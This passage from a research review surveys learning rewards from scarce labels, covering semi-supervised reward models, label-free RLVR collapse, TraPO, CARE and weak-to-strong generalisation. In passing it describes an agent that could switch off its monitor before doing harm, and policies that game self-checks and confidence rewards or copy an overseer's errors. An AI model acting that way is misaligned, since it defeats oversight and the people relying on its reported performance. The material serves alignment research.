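where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all possible runs, which the method estimates from samples. The first term raises the scores of the recorded runs. The second lowers the scores of everything else that $R$ rates highly, including the current policy's failures.

The table gives success rates over a range of environments, both labelled and unlabelled.

| Task | Training only where rewards exist | Reward model fitted to the labels | Inverse reinforcement learning | True reward everywhere |
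|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering round an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Moving an arm of varying mass | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jumping a wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In a fourth task, an arm had to find its target from a camera image. The method raised success from 69% to 92%, while training with the true reward reached 100%.

In two of the tasks, using a reward model fitted only to the labels worked worse than ignoring the unlabelled environments. The model had to extrapolate to situations outside its training data, and the policy was trained on its mistakes. Finn and colleagues got better results by also using the unlabelled experience to fit the reward. In two tasks, their method outperformed training with the true reward, which they attribute to the learned reward giving more guidance on the way to the goal. This is limited evidence, though, because the simulations were small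 and the policy trained with the true reward succeeded only 36% of the time on the obstacle task, which suggests that it had not learned the task well.

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on fixed recordings, so it could not try anything new. They had about 8,000 episodes of a simulated robot arm for each of four tasks, such as putting an object into a box. For each task, between 16 and 47 successful episodes had labels marking each time step as solved or unsolved. They trained the reward model on these episodes and treated every step of the unlabelled episodes as unsolved.

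Some of those assumed labels were wrong, because the unlabelled episodes included successes. But recording stopped 20 steps after a success, or after 400 steps without one, so the task was probably still unsolved at most steps. Policies trained with this reward model performed nearly as well as those trained with the true reward, and using eight times as many labels made little difference. Policies usually did much worse when the reward model was trained only on the labelled episodes.

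These label counts somewhat understate the annotation required, because Konyushkova and colleagues annotated another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose between versions of the reward model, for a total of 95 to 117. The result also depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Their main algorithm largely imitates recorded actions and uses the reward to decide which ones to imitate, which limits the damage from a wrong reward. A second algorithm, D4PG, learned something on all four tasks with the true reward but failed completely with a learned one.

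### Choosing what to ask

In their 2017 work on human comparisons, Christiano and colleagues tested active queries by training several reward models and asking about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most. With 700 comparisons generated from the true reward, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks, and with 1,400 they did slightly better. About 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of someone's time, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Atari games were harder, and agents trained with 5,500 human comparisons per game learned most of the games but often did worse than agents that saw the score.

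Choosing queries by disagreement helped less than one might expect, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. The timing of the labels mattered more. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the policy moved on to behaviour that the reward model had not been trained on. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on endlessly.

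Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) combined queries with pseudo-labels in *SURF*. They used the reward model to label more pairs of clips and kept only the labels it predicted with high confidence. They also cut shorter clips from the labelled ones, assuming that small changes in where a clip starts and ends rarely change which clip is better. Both steps reduced the number of comparisons needed to train simulated robots.

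*Active Reinforcement Learning: Observing Rewards at a Cost* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that must pay for each reward they see. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.5, while another pays the same unknown amount every time, either 1 or 0 with equal probability. The agent collects its winnings at the end and has to pay 2 to see a single result. Playing the unknown machine without paying teaches it nothing. If it pays on the first play, it can expect 0.75 instead of 0.5 from each later play, so the gain over $T$ plays is $0.25(T-1)-2$. Paying is therefore worthwhile if there are more than nine plays. In realistic problems, the exact value of seeing a reward is intractable to compute, so Krueger and colleagues had to use rules of thumb.

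Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) generalised this in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. A separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees its reward, and the agent may have to act to switch the monitor on. Hidden rewards still count towards the agent's true performance. This matters for safety because an agent that treated them as zero could improve its apparent score by switching the monitor off before doing something harmful.

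### Reward models for language

Language models generate answers easily, so unlabelled data is plentiful. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) combined 611 labelled comparisons with 20,786 single answers from a collection of chatbot conversations. They trained the policy directly and scored each answer by the average log-probability the policy gave to its tokens.

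Each unlabelled example had only one answer, so it couldn't be used as a comparison. Instead, the method finds the score threshold that best separates winning from losing answers in the labelled comparisons, then treats unlabelled answers above it as winners and those below it as losers. Training begins with the real comparisons and gradually shifts towards these pseudo-labels. By the end, the real comparisons can have as little as 2.9% of the weight, which is their share of the data.

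The method worked well for Mistral-7B, a small open model. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred Mistral's answers to those of a reference model 26.7% of the time, after adjusting for length. The best competing method reached 18.2% with the same labels and 19.1% with ten times as many. With Llama-3-8B, the method only matched the best competitor, at about 15%.

Part of the gain may come from imitating the 20,786 additional answers, which most of the competing methods never saw. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the trained model explains how to sew on a button with the same sort of numbered steps as an answer in the unlabelled data. But the starting models had already trained on the same collection of conversations, so there may have been little left to imitate.

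Using a single threshold also assumes that scores mean the same thing for different prompts, which training on comparisons between answers to the same prompt doesn't ensure. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to one prompt scores of 101 and 100, and two answers to another prompt scores of 1 and 0. It may have ranked both pairs correctly, but pseudo-labelling with a threshold of 50 would mark both answers to the first prompt as good and both answers to the second as bad.

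*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this when training reward models for individual users, who each supply only a few dozen comparisons. It penalises the square of each pair's average score, which pulls the scores of both pairs in the example towards 0.5 and −0.5. The method then converts scores into probabilities using a separate curve for each user, fitted only to that user's real labels, and discards uncertain cases.

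Across four settings, adding pseudo-labels without this penalty lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points for users whose comparisons were in the original training data, while adding them with the penalty raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. In one setting built from human ratings, accuracy was 70.9% with labels only, 66.5% with uncentred pseudo-labels and 71.6% with the full method.

The gains were larger when the labels were worse, but they also depended on the source of the unlabelled answers. When Xu and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels, pseudo-labels added 3.2 points if the unlabelled answers came from the same language models as the labelled ones, but only 0.7 points if they all came from other models.

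In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model to write two different answers to each prompt, without pseudo-labels or any other indication of which was better. They then trained it to choose between answers. The idea is that a model that has learned how answers vary needs fewer labels to learn which variations people like.

In the clearest test, every model received 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries. Without the unlabelled stage, accuracy was 56.5%, not far above guessing. Accuracy was 67.4% after training on 100,000 unlabelled pairs that excluded summaries, 71.6% with a general mixture, and 74.7% when all the pairs were summaries. As in *PerSPL*, unlabelled data helped more when it resembled the task.

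The full model reached 75.6% with only 3,000 comparisons of summaries, while a model trained on 92,000 reached 77.8%. The full model needed so few partly because it had already trained on a large general set of labelled comparisons.

Wang and colleagues also tested these reward models with best-of-$n$ sampling, drawing up to 244 answers per prompt and measuring the quality of the chosen one with a separate reward model. Quality began to fall after about 50 answers with the ordinary reward models, the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues described, but did not fall with *GRAM*. This is better evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs, although the measure of quality was also a learned model.

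A successor, *GRAM-R2* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), returned to pseudo-labels on a much larger scale. The reward model trained first on a million labelled comparisons, then on three rounds of 500,000 unlabelled ones that it labelled itself. A second model wrote a justification for each label. The reward model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, compared with 79.2% for a similar model trained only on the same labelled comparisons. The self-labelled comparisons were not the only difference between the two models, since the higher-scoring one also learned from the written justifications. The result is also weak evidence about learning from few labels, because training began with a million.

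### When a model trains on its own mistakes

The main danger of pseudo-labelling is confirmation bias. A reward model that wrongly scores long answers higher will label them as better. Training on those labels raises the model's confidence in the error, so more of the same mistakes pass the confidence filter in the next round.

Even a fairly good reward model can produce more wrong labels than there are real comparisons. Suppose there are 500 real comparisons and 10,000 unlabelled pairs, and the model is right 80% of the time. It produces 2,000 wrong labels, four times the number of real comparisons. If a confidence filter keeps 6,000 pairs and raises accuracy to 90%, 600 wrong labels remain. Like the wrong labels in Zhu and Kang's experiments, these are the model's own mistakes, so it learns them easily and they tend not to average out.

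One of Lee and colleagues' tests may show the effect. They trained a small model to prefer the shortest word in a prompt to the longest, using ten labelled pairs and 1,000 unlabelled examples. With half the labels reversed, the labels should contain almost no information about the rule, yet the model still chose correctly 75.7% of the time. With 100 labelled pairs, half of them reversed, it did so 56.3% of the time. Lee and colleagues present this as robustness to noise. Another explanation is that the model already tended to choose short words and pseudo-labelling strengthened that tendency. If so, pseudo-labelling would have made the model worse at the task if it had started with a tendency to choose long words.

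Researchers have several ways to slow the build-up of errors. One version of Konyushkova and colleagues' method uses only whole-episode labels. It splits the data in half, trains a reward model on each half, and uses each model to label the other half, so that neither can memorise its own guesses. Xu and colleagues reset the reward model to random values before each round. In *GRAM-R2*, Wang and colleagues sample the model's judgement several times and take the majority.

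These methods work best on mistakes that vary from run to run. A majority vote can filter those out, but it won't remove a model's consistent preference for long answers. Two models trained on separate halves of the same data will probably share that preference. Correcting it requires real labels for cases where the longer answer is worse, and disagreement between models won't reveal those cases if all the models have the same preference. This is another reason to label some behaviour at random and to search deliberately for failures.

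### Are a few labels enough?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has objected that a small number of evaluations may not contain enough information to determine the reward. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so 100 labels carry at most 100 bits. A reward model with a million 16-bit parameters takes 16 million bits to specify, so the labels cannot fully determine it.

Reward labels may not need to carry much information. If the agent already has 1,000 candidate signals, one of which tracks the reward, about 10 bits are enough to identify it. In the Atari example, the labels only have to establish that the number in the corner of the screen matters. The agent can get the rest of the information from unlabelled experience or earlier training. The language experiments worked in roughly this way. *PerSPL* started from a frozen reward model that had already learned from other people's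 preferences, which helps explain how a few dozen comparisons per user could be enough.

Shah's objection is stronger when two candidate rewards agree on every labelled episode. For example, a reward for "the user pressed the button" and one for "something pressed the button" give identical labels until the labelled set includes an episode with tampering. A thousand more labels on ordinary episodes would not distinguish them. With a fixed labelling budget, the choice of episodes may therefore matter more than the number of labels.

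Christiano discussed the cost of oversight with Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI alignment. Christiano's rule was that if the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the policy, it should judge fewer than one in ten of the policy's runs. An overseer that costs $k$ times as much as the policy and judges a fraction $f$ of runs multiplies the total cost by $1+kf$, so with $k=10$ and $f=0.1$, the cost doubles. Unless the budget grows, a better overseer that costs more to run can provide fewer labels. If amplification produces an overseer that costs 10,000 times as much as the policy, doubling the total cost pays for only 100 labels per million runs.

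Dai asked whether an agent trained this way could compete with one trained on a simple reward. It would have to use some of its capacity to model a complicated overseer, and could test fewer possible actions. A separate reward model partly solves this problem because it can score millions of actions between the overseer's evaluations, though the policy may then exploit the reward model's errors. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown might be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning.

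The robot experiments are partly encouraging on Dai's question, since some agents with few labels performed nearly as well as those that always saw the true reward. For language models, much of the evidence concerns how accurately a reward model ranks fixed answers. It does not establish how well a policy would perform after long training against that model when the overseer is expensive enough to make labels scarce.

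## Can a language model train on its own answers when few are checked?

RLVR tests learning from few labels more directly than ranking fixed answers does, because it trains the policy itself, which can then be scored on how many benchmark problems it solves. In mathematics, the label is a problem's reference answer. When most problems don't have one, the reward has to come from the model, usually on the assumption that answers it gives often or confidently are more likely to be right. These rewards are based on pseudo-labels, as in the reward-model experiments, but here the pseudo-labels reward the policy directly and change as it changes.

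### Rewards from agreement and confidence

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a method from 2025, samples several answers to a problem and treats the most common one as correct. If the eight answers are 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 and 7, the four 12s earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, whether or not 12 is right. This is usually called majority voting, although the most common answer doesn't need a majority.

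Other methods reward the model's confidence without comparing answers. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The reward can be the probability of the whole answer, the average log-probability of its tokens, or a measure of how concentrated those probabilities were at each step.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what such rewards do to a model. Take majority voting on a single problem, and let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that agree with the winner. Suppose that each round of training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the policy at the start of that round. The best policy multiplies the probability of every agreeing answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The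 new share is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The table applies this formula to two problems, with $\beta=1$. On the first, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the second, it gives a wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40%.

| Full rounds of training | Problem 1: right answer | Problem 2: wrong answer | Problem 2: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
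| 0 | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 69.0% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 85.8% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 94.3% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0.6% |

The reward does not distinguish between the two problems, so training makes the model nearly certain of its answers to both. In practice, each update covers only part of a full round, and the vote is a small sample. With eight answers to the second problem, the wrong answer gets more votes than the right one about 48% of the time and fewer about 36% of the time (the rest are ties). Chance early in training could therefore still determine which answer wins when the two are close.

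Accuracy can improve a lot this way without the model learning anything new. Suppose seven problems in ten are like the first and three are like the second. The model starts with 54% of its answers right and ends with almost 70%. But the original model would also have scored 70% if someone had taken a vote over many of its answers to each problem, so training has only made single answers as good as the vote.

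He and colleagues proved that under majority voting, the winning answer's share approaches 100% if the same answer always wins and every update increases its share. They tested this by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. Over 50 steps, the winning answers' shares rose from between 6.6% and 15.1% to between 98.5% and 99.8%. For most confidence rewards, they give only a proof sketch, which uses the same feedback loop. A more probable answer earns more reward, which makes it even more probable. Self-certainty, which rewards predictions for being far from uniform, needs a separate argument.

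### Why the gains do not last

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority-vote answers worked as well as training on the true answers, or slightly better, on three competition benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. They tried five label-free rewards and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per problem. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings for majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

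The theorem explains the early rise better than the later fall. If the winning answer to every problem stayed the same, the model in the example above would settle near 70%. In the experiment, the rewards became less accurate, so some winning answers must have changed from right to wrong. This probably happened because all the problems share the same model parameters, so an update that strengthens a wrong answer to one problem can change the answers to others. The test with four separate problems could not detect this effect.

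The model collapsed sooner when each vote included more answers. With 32 answers per problem it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer finished the whole dataset without collapsing. A larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, but it also reinforces that answer faster, including when it is wrong.

The confidence rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer favours short answers, because the token probabilities are multiplied together. If every token has probability 0.9, a 10-token answer has probability 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003. The model trained this way learned to write very short answers. Averaging over tokens removes the length penalty, but predictable text raises the average, and models trained on the averaged rewards filled their answers with repetition.

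He and colleagues call the rise and fall universal, which slightly overstates their results. Self-certainty stayed stable in several of their tests, though with little improvement. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, already trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout one run. The Llama models all collapsed, the base version by step 40. Size did not help in their comparisons, where a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion one.

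The time a model takes to collapse may help predict how much it would gain from ordinary RLVR with true answers. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting also gained more from RLVR, and measuring the time to collapse took 5.6 times fewer tokens. According to He and colleagues, this test needs no answer key. However, they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, and checking that requires a key.

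### Small test sets and outside checks

Majority voting was much safer on small sets of problems. He and colleagues ran 600 training steps on sets ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model learned to earn rewards for wrong answers. In three repeated runs, the 32-problem set never caused a collapse and the 512-problem set always did. With 512 problems, the policy also moved about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as it did with 32. They argue that the model can memorise answers to a few problems through small local changes, while fitting hundreds of problems changes how it answers in general.

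This suits test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer without seeing the correct answers. Majority voting improved the score on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC competition. Scores on AIME 2024, which was not used in training, also rose. The training was safe only in the sense that performance did not collapse. The model still becomes more certain of its wrong answers, which matters if someone relies on its confidence.

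One result from He and colleagues is harder to interpret. They picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong, and trained the model on its own votes. After 100 steps, none of the most common answers was right, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. They take this as evidence that sharpening on one problem can help on another. But the improvement also resembles the gains that Shao and colleagues obtained from incorrect rewards, which may have come from strengthening habits the Qwen models already had. In a smaller test, training on single problems whose most common answer was wrong corrected the model's answers to two unseen problems. This is also hard to interpret, because the model's own confidence was already known to steer it towards the right answer on those two problems.

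A reward that does not depend on the model's confidence could avoid the feedback loop. A program can run code and a proof checker can check a formal proof, and both remain as reliable when the policy changes. He and colleagues tested a weaker version of this idea on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. Finding a solution can take some search, but checking it takes only a little arithmetic. The model wrote solutions and then checked each one under a separate prompt, and its verdict was used as the reward.

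This worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy found ways to exploit the checker. They later recovered, and the true success rate kept rising throughout. An instruction-tuned version of the model improved from above 60% to over 80%, but the base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, and the accuracy of its rewards settled somewhere above 50%. This is preliminary evidence, since a short program can check Countdown perfectly and the model was still marking its own work. It supports the idea that self-checking helps when checking is easy, but we can learn little from it about tasks where the model would repeat its mistake when checking its answer.

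### Using a few true answers to select the rest

If unreliable votes cause the collapse, a small answer key might help a designer find the reliable ones. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (*TRAPO*, 2025) first tried training on true answers where they had them and on votes or confidence elsewhere. With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, the best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than training on the labelled problems alone, while the mixture that used majority voting scored 0.2 points lower.

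Their own method, TraPO, compares how the model progresses on labelled and unlabelled problems. It has four steps:

1. In each pass through the data, the model answers every problem eight times. For a labelled problem, the pass rate is the share of answers that match the key. For an unlabelled one, it is the share that match the most common answer.
2. The method keeps a record of each problem's pass rates over time, called its trajectory. During a warm-up of about eight passes, the policy trains on the labelled problems only, while the method records trajectories for all of them.
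3. It measures how similar each unlabelled trajectory is to the average trajectory of the labelled problems. Unlabelled problems that it later accepts join this average.
4. A mask of ones and zeros then lets the accepted problems contribute to training, with the majority answer as their key, and blocks the others.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two trajectories, treated as vectors:

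$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_t u_t\,v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t v_t^2}}$$

where $u_t$ is the unlabelled problem's pass rate at pass $t$ and $v_t$ is the average for the reliable problems. Suppose that the average rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An unlabelled problem with pass rates of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75 has a similarity of 0.99. One that goes the other way, from 0.75 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, has a similarity of 0.73.

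Agreement can rise on a wrong answer too, so a rising trajectory does not establish that the majority answer is right. It is better evidence during the warm-up, when the policy trains only on true answers. The model is not yet trained on its own votes, so growing agreement on an unlabelled problem probably comes from something it learned on the labelled ones. Once an unlabelled problem joins the training, agreement on it will tend to rise whether the answer is right or wrong.

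Yang and colleagues found this signal informative. When they used true pass rates for the unlabelled problems, the 10% with the most similar trajectories did over 40% better than the 10% with the least similar ones, and the relationship remained strong with pass rates based on votes. They accept a problem if it is among the most similar 10% or if its similarity is at least 0.4, but this threshold, as printed, seems to exclude very little. Pass rates are never negative, so even the falling trajectory in the example qualifies.

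Their main results use Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model from the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, and average its scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 19.0% |
| 45,000 unlabelled problems, best label-free method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6% |
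| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5% |

A thousand labelled problems helped more than 45,000 unlabelled ones. TraPO then achieved about 86% of the gain (3.2 of 3.7 points) that labelling the other 3,000 problems would have brought. This is the strongest result in the paper, because TraPO and the fully labelled run had the same 4,000 problems available and differed mainly in how many had answer keys.

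The better-known claim, that TraPO outperforms full supervision with about a tenth of the labels, is weaker. The abstract says it did so on all benchmarks, but of the six mathematics benchmarks, it did worse on AIME 2024 and AMC and the same on Minerva. Its lead on the mathematics average was 0.1 points, and its lead on MATH-500, 84.6% to 84.4%, was one problem out of 500. It led more clearly on three general reasoning and science tests, averaging 59.7% against 57.3%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that many passes over a small set can work better than fewer passes over a large one, so some of the result may come from repetition, and a fairer test would give the fully supervised model the same benefit. They also used a validation set to choose the best checkpoint of each run, so the label counts leave out some answers that the method needed, as they did in Konyushkova and colleagues' robot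 experiments.

Contamination is again a concern with this model. On AIME 2025, which came after its training data, TraPO scored 13.8% with 1,000 labels, and training on the labels alone scored 13.5%. With 4,000 labels, the scores were 17.1% and 14.8%. AIME has few questions, so both differences are imprecise, but the small one at 1,000 labels is a reason for some caution about the main reported gain.

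TraPO also helped when the unlabelled problems came from other subjects. With 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems, it scored 41.0% on mathematics and 56.9% on the general tests. Labelling all 2,000 gave 41.9% and 57.8%. Adding majority-vote answers to the unlabelled problems, without selecting among them, gave 35.2% and 45.8%, which was worse than training on the labelled mathematics problems alone.

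With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO kept improving. But Yang and colleagues found that the labelled problems were a poorer guide when the model gained little from training on them, and they recommend the method mainly where ordinary RLVR already works well. This restriction is significant because designers would most like unlabelled data to help where supervised training struggles.

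### Choosing which answers to check

TraPO starts with a fixed set of labelled problems. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead let the learner choose which problems to have labelled as training proceeds, a setting they call RLAVR (reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards). They first confirmed that wrong majority votes cause the collapse. Three Qwen3 models deteriorated when they trained on majority votes, but remained stable when the researchers used the true answers to remove the wrong votes.

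Correcting some wrong votes helps much more than correcting others. Researchers call the rewards advantages once GRPO has normalised them within a group. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a key by the distance between the advantages it produces and those from the vote:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert$$

where $A$ is the list of advantages from the true answer and $\tilde A$ is the list from the vote. They call this distance the corrective advantage gap.

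Suppose five of eight answers agree on a wrong result. If the other three are right, the true key reverses every advantage, and the gap is about 5.66, the largest possible for eight answers. If the other three are also wrong, the true key gives every answer a reward of 0, so the problem provides no training signal for GRPO and the gap is about 2.83. In both cases, getting the key prevents training from rewarding the wrong majority answer, but only in the first case does it also give the model something to learn. When the vote is right, the gap is 0 and getting the key changes nothing.

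The models improved most when Wang and colleagues used their limited number of checks on the problems with the largest gaps. Training still collapsed when they chose problems at random or by how the answers were distributed. Calculating the gap requires knowing the answer, so the improvement is an upper limit on what choosing problems well could achieve.

The practical method, CARE, estimates the gap with two small classifiers. Both use information available after sampling, such as the lengths of the answers, the distribution of votes and the model's internal activations at the end of each answer. The first classifier predicts whether the vote is right. CARE trains without a key on the problems whose votes are most likely to be right according to this classifier, and gives them less weight the less certain the classifier is. For the remaining problems, the second classifier predicts how many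 of the minority answers are right, which determines the gap. CARE obtains keys for the problems with the largest expected gaps and discards the rest. It also uses each new key to train the classifiers.

Wang and colleagues report that CARE, with keys for 20% of the problems, consistently did better than TTRL on mathematics and logic puzzles and came much closer to full supervision. Some improvement is to be expected, because TTRL uses no keys. Their ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, are more relevant, and they report that these support both classifiers and the decision to discard problems. One weakness is that keys go only to problems whose vote the first classifier rates as unreliable. If it confidently rates a certain kind of wrong answer as reliable, it may never get the label that would correct it, so here too some keys should go to problems chosen at random.

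*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returns to a fixed labelled set but tries to use more of the unlabelled problems. Zhu and Yang, who also led the work on TraPO, estimate that TraPO uses only about 12.3% of the unlabelled problems whose majority answers are reliable. They say this is because the average pass rate rises smoothly, while the pass rate on a single problem often goes up and down even when the model is learning it properly. Such a low figure is surprising given TraPO's lenient published threshold, so the two sets of experiments may have applied the rule differently.

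GeoMin uses the model's internal activations instead. At the end of each answer, it takes the vector of activations in every layer and keeps only its direction, not its length. In the original model, the directions for right and wrong answers are not clearly separate, but they begin to separate as training proceeds. The first stage therefore uses only labelled problems. It fits one distribution of directions to the right answers and another to the wrong ones, and gives three times the usual weight to problems where the two distributions still overlap.

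The second stage adds the unlabelled problems. A majority answer gets a high score if the answers that agree with it point in the "right" direction and the dissenting answers point in the "wrong" one. The method uses the 10% of layers that best separate the labelled answers. It then divides the scores into a high group and a low group, and trains on the problems that are more likely to belong to the high group. As the policy changes, the method uses the labelled answers to keep the two distributions up to date.

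Zhu and colleagues report an F1 score of 89.0% for the selection. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the method accepts. If the two shares were equal, about one accepted answer in nine would be wrong. With Qwen3-8B-Base, they report accuracy 4.1 points higher than the strongest competing method on mathematics and 1.7 points higher on other subjects. They again claim to beat full supervision with 10% of the labels. As with TraPO, this comparison depends heavily on how well the fully supervised model was trained.

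### Beyond short answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics problems with short final answers. The logic puzzles widen the range somewhat, as do the general tests that Yang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues added, but these also have definite answers. Majority voting requires telling when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but not for essays or business plans, where no two attempts will match exactly. TraPO, CARE and GeoMin share this limitation because they use votes to make their pseudo-labels. Confidence rewards can apply to any text, but they were among the quickest to collapse.

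The studies also use similar models, mostly versions of Qwen with 8 billion parameters or fewer, with Llama as the usual comparison. Yang et al. say they lacked the computing power to test larger ones. He et al. found that bigger models can collapse sooner, so it is risky to assume that the results will carry over to frontier systems.

These experiments also assume that the few labels are correct. Answer keys for competition problems usually are, but an overseer who cannot do the task may give labels that are wrong in consistent ways. TraPO would then select unlabelled problems on which the model's progress resembles its progress on the labelled ones, and GeoMin would learn which activations accompany the overseer's approval.

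## Can a strong model learn the right thing from a weaker overseer's labels?

Suppose an overseer marks 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect. It labels the 800 easy ones correctly but mislabels 150 of the 200 hard ones. A model that learned to recognise correct answers would agree with 850 of the labels, while one that learned to predict the overseer would agree with all 1,000. Since training rewards agreement with the labels, it seems to favour the model that reproduces the overseer's mistakes.

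There are two reasons to hope that a strong model will learn to answer correctly rather than copy the overseer's mistakes. First, a large language model has already trained on a lot of text and may have learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The labels then only need to indicate which distinction the designer wants. Second, the overseer's mistakes may be hard to predict. If the model finds no pattern in them, "correct" is the best rule it can learn, even though it fits only 85% of the labels. But if the overseer rejects every hard answer longer than a page, "correct and under a page" is easy to learn and fits better.

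Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a strong model outperforms the weak overseer that labelled its training data. OpenAI researchers studied it in 2023 with a small language model in place of the human overseer.

### How much of the gap does the student recover?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on true labels for half of a dataset. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled the other half, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

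$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

A high PGR doesn't always mean that the weak labels helped much. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that a strong model may outperform its supervisor before it trains on any labels. If the large model in the example already scored 74%, the weak labels added only one point. In chess, some of the models that Burns and colleagues trained on weak labels did worse than the same model with no further training.

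The students were models from the GPT-4 family, up to GPT-4 itself. On 22 language classification tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the supervisor and student were similar in size.

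The weakest result was on reward modelling, the task that matters most here, which was tested on comparisons from ChatGPT's training data. Students typically recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately the reward models ranked fixed answers. A policy trained against these models could exploit the errors they copied from the supervisor, so results could be worse in practice.

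Burns and colleagues found several ways to improve these results, though none worked everywhere. The most successful was a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own predictions. The training target for each example is

$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,s$$

where $w$ is the probability that the supervisor gives to "correct", and $s$ is the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. With $\alpha=0.75$, suppose the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.2 but the student considers it correct. The target is then $0.25\times0.2+0.75\times1=0.8$, so the student can keep disagreeing. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

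The confidence loss is a form of pseudo-labelling, so it can also reinforce the student's own mistakes. To keep it stable, Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as correct. This suited their datasets, which they had balanced, but a designer who can't check the labels may not know what share should count as correct.

Taking smaller steps, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one, helped in chess but did not improve reward modelling. In reward modelling, first training the student on the text of the conversations, without any preference labels, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Like the unlabelled training stage in *GRAM*, this probably made the relevant differences between answers easier to learn.

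### Which mistakes does the student copy?

Students often improved at first and then became less accurate as they learned the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the true labels.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but it may depend on the kind of mistakes small language models make. When Burns and colleagues created sets of labels with the same number of errors but different patterns, the results varied widely. Students could largely overcome random errors, but they quickly learned errors that fell on the longest prompts.

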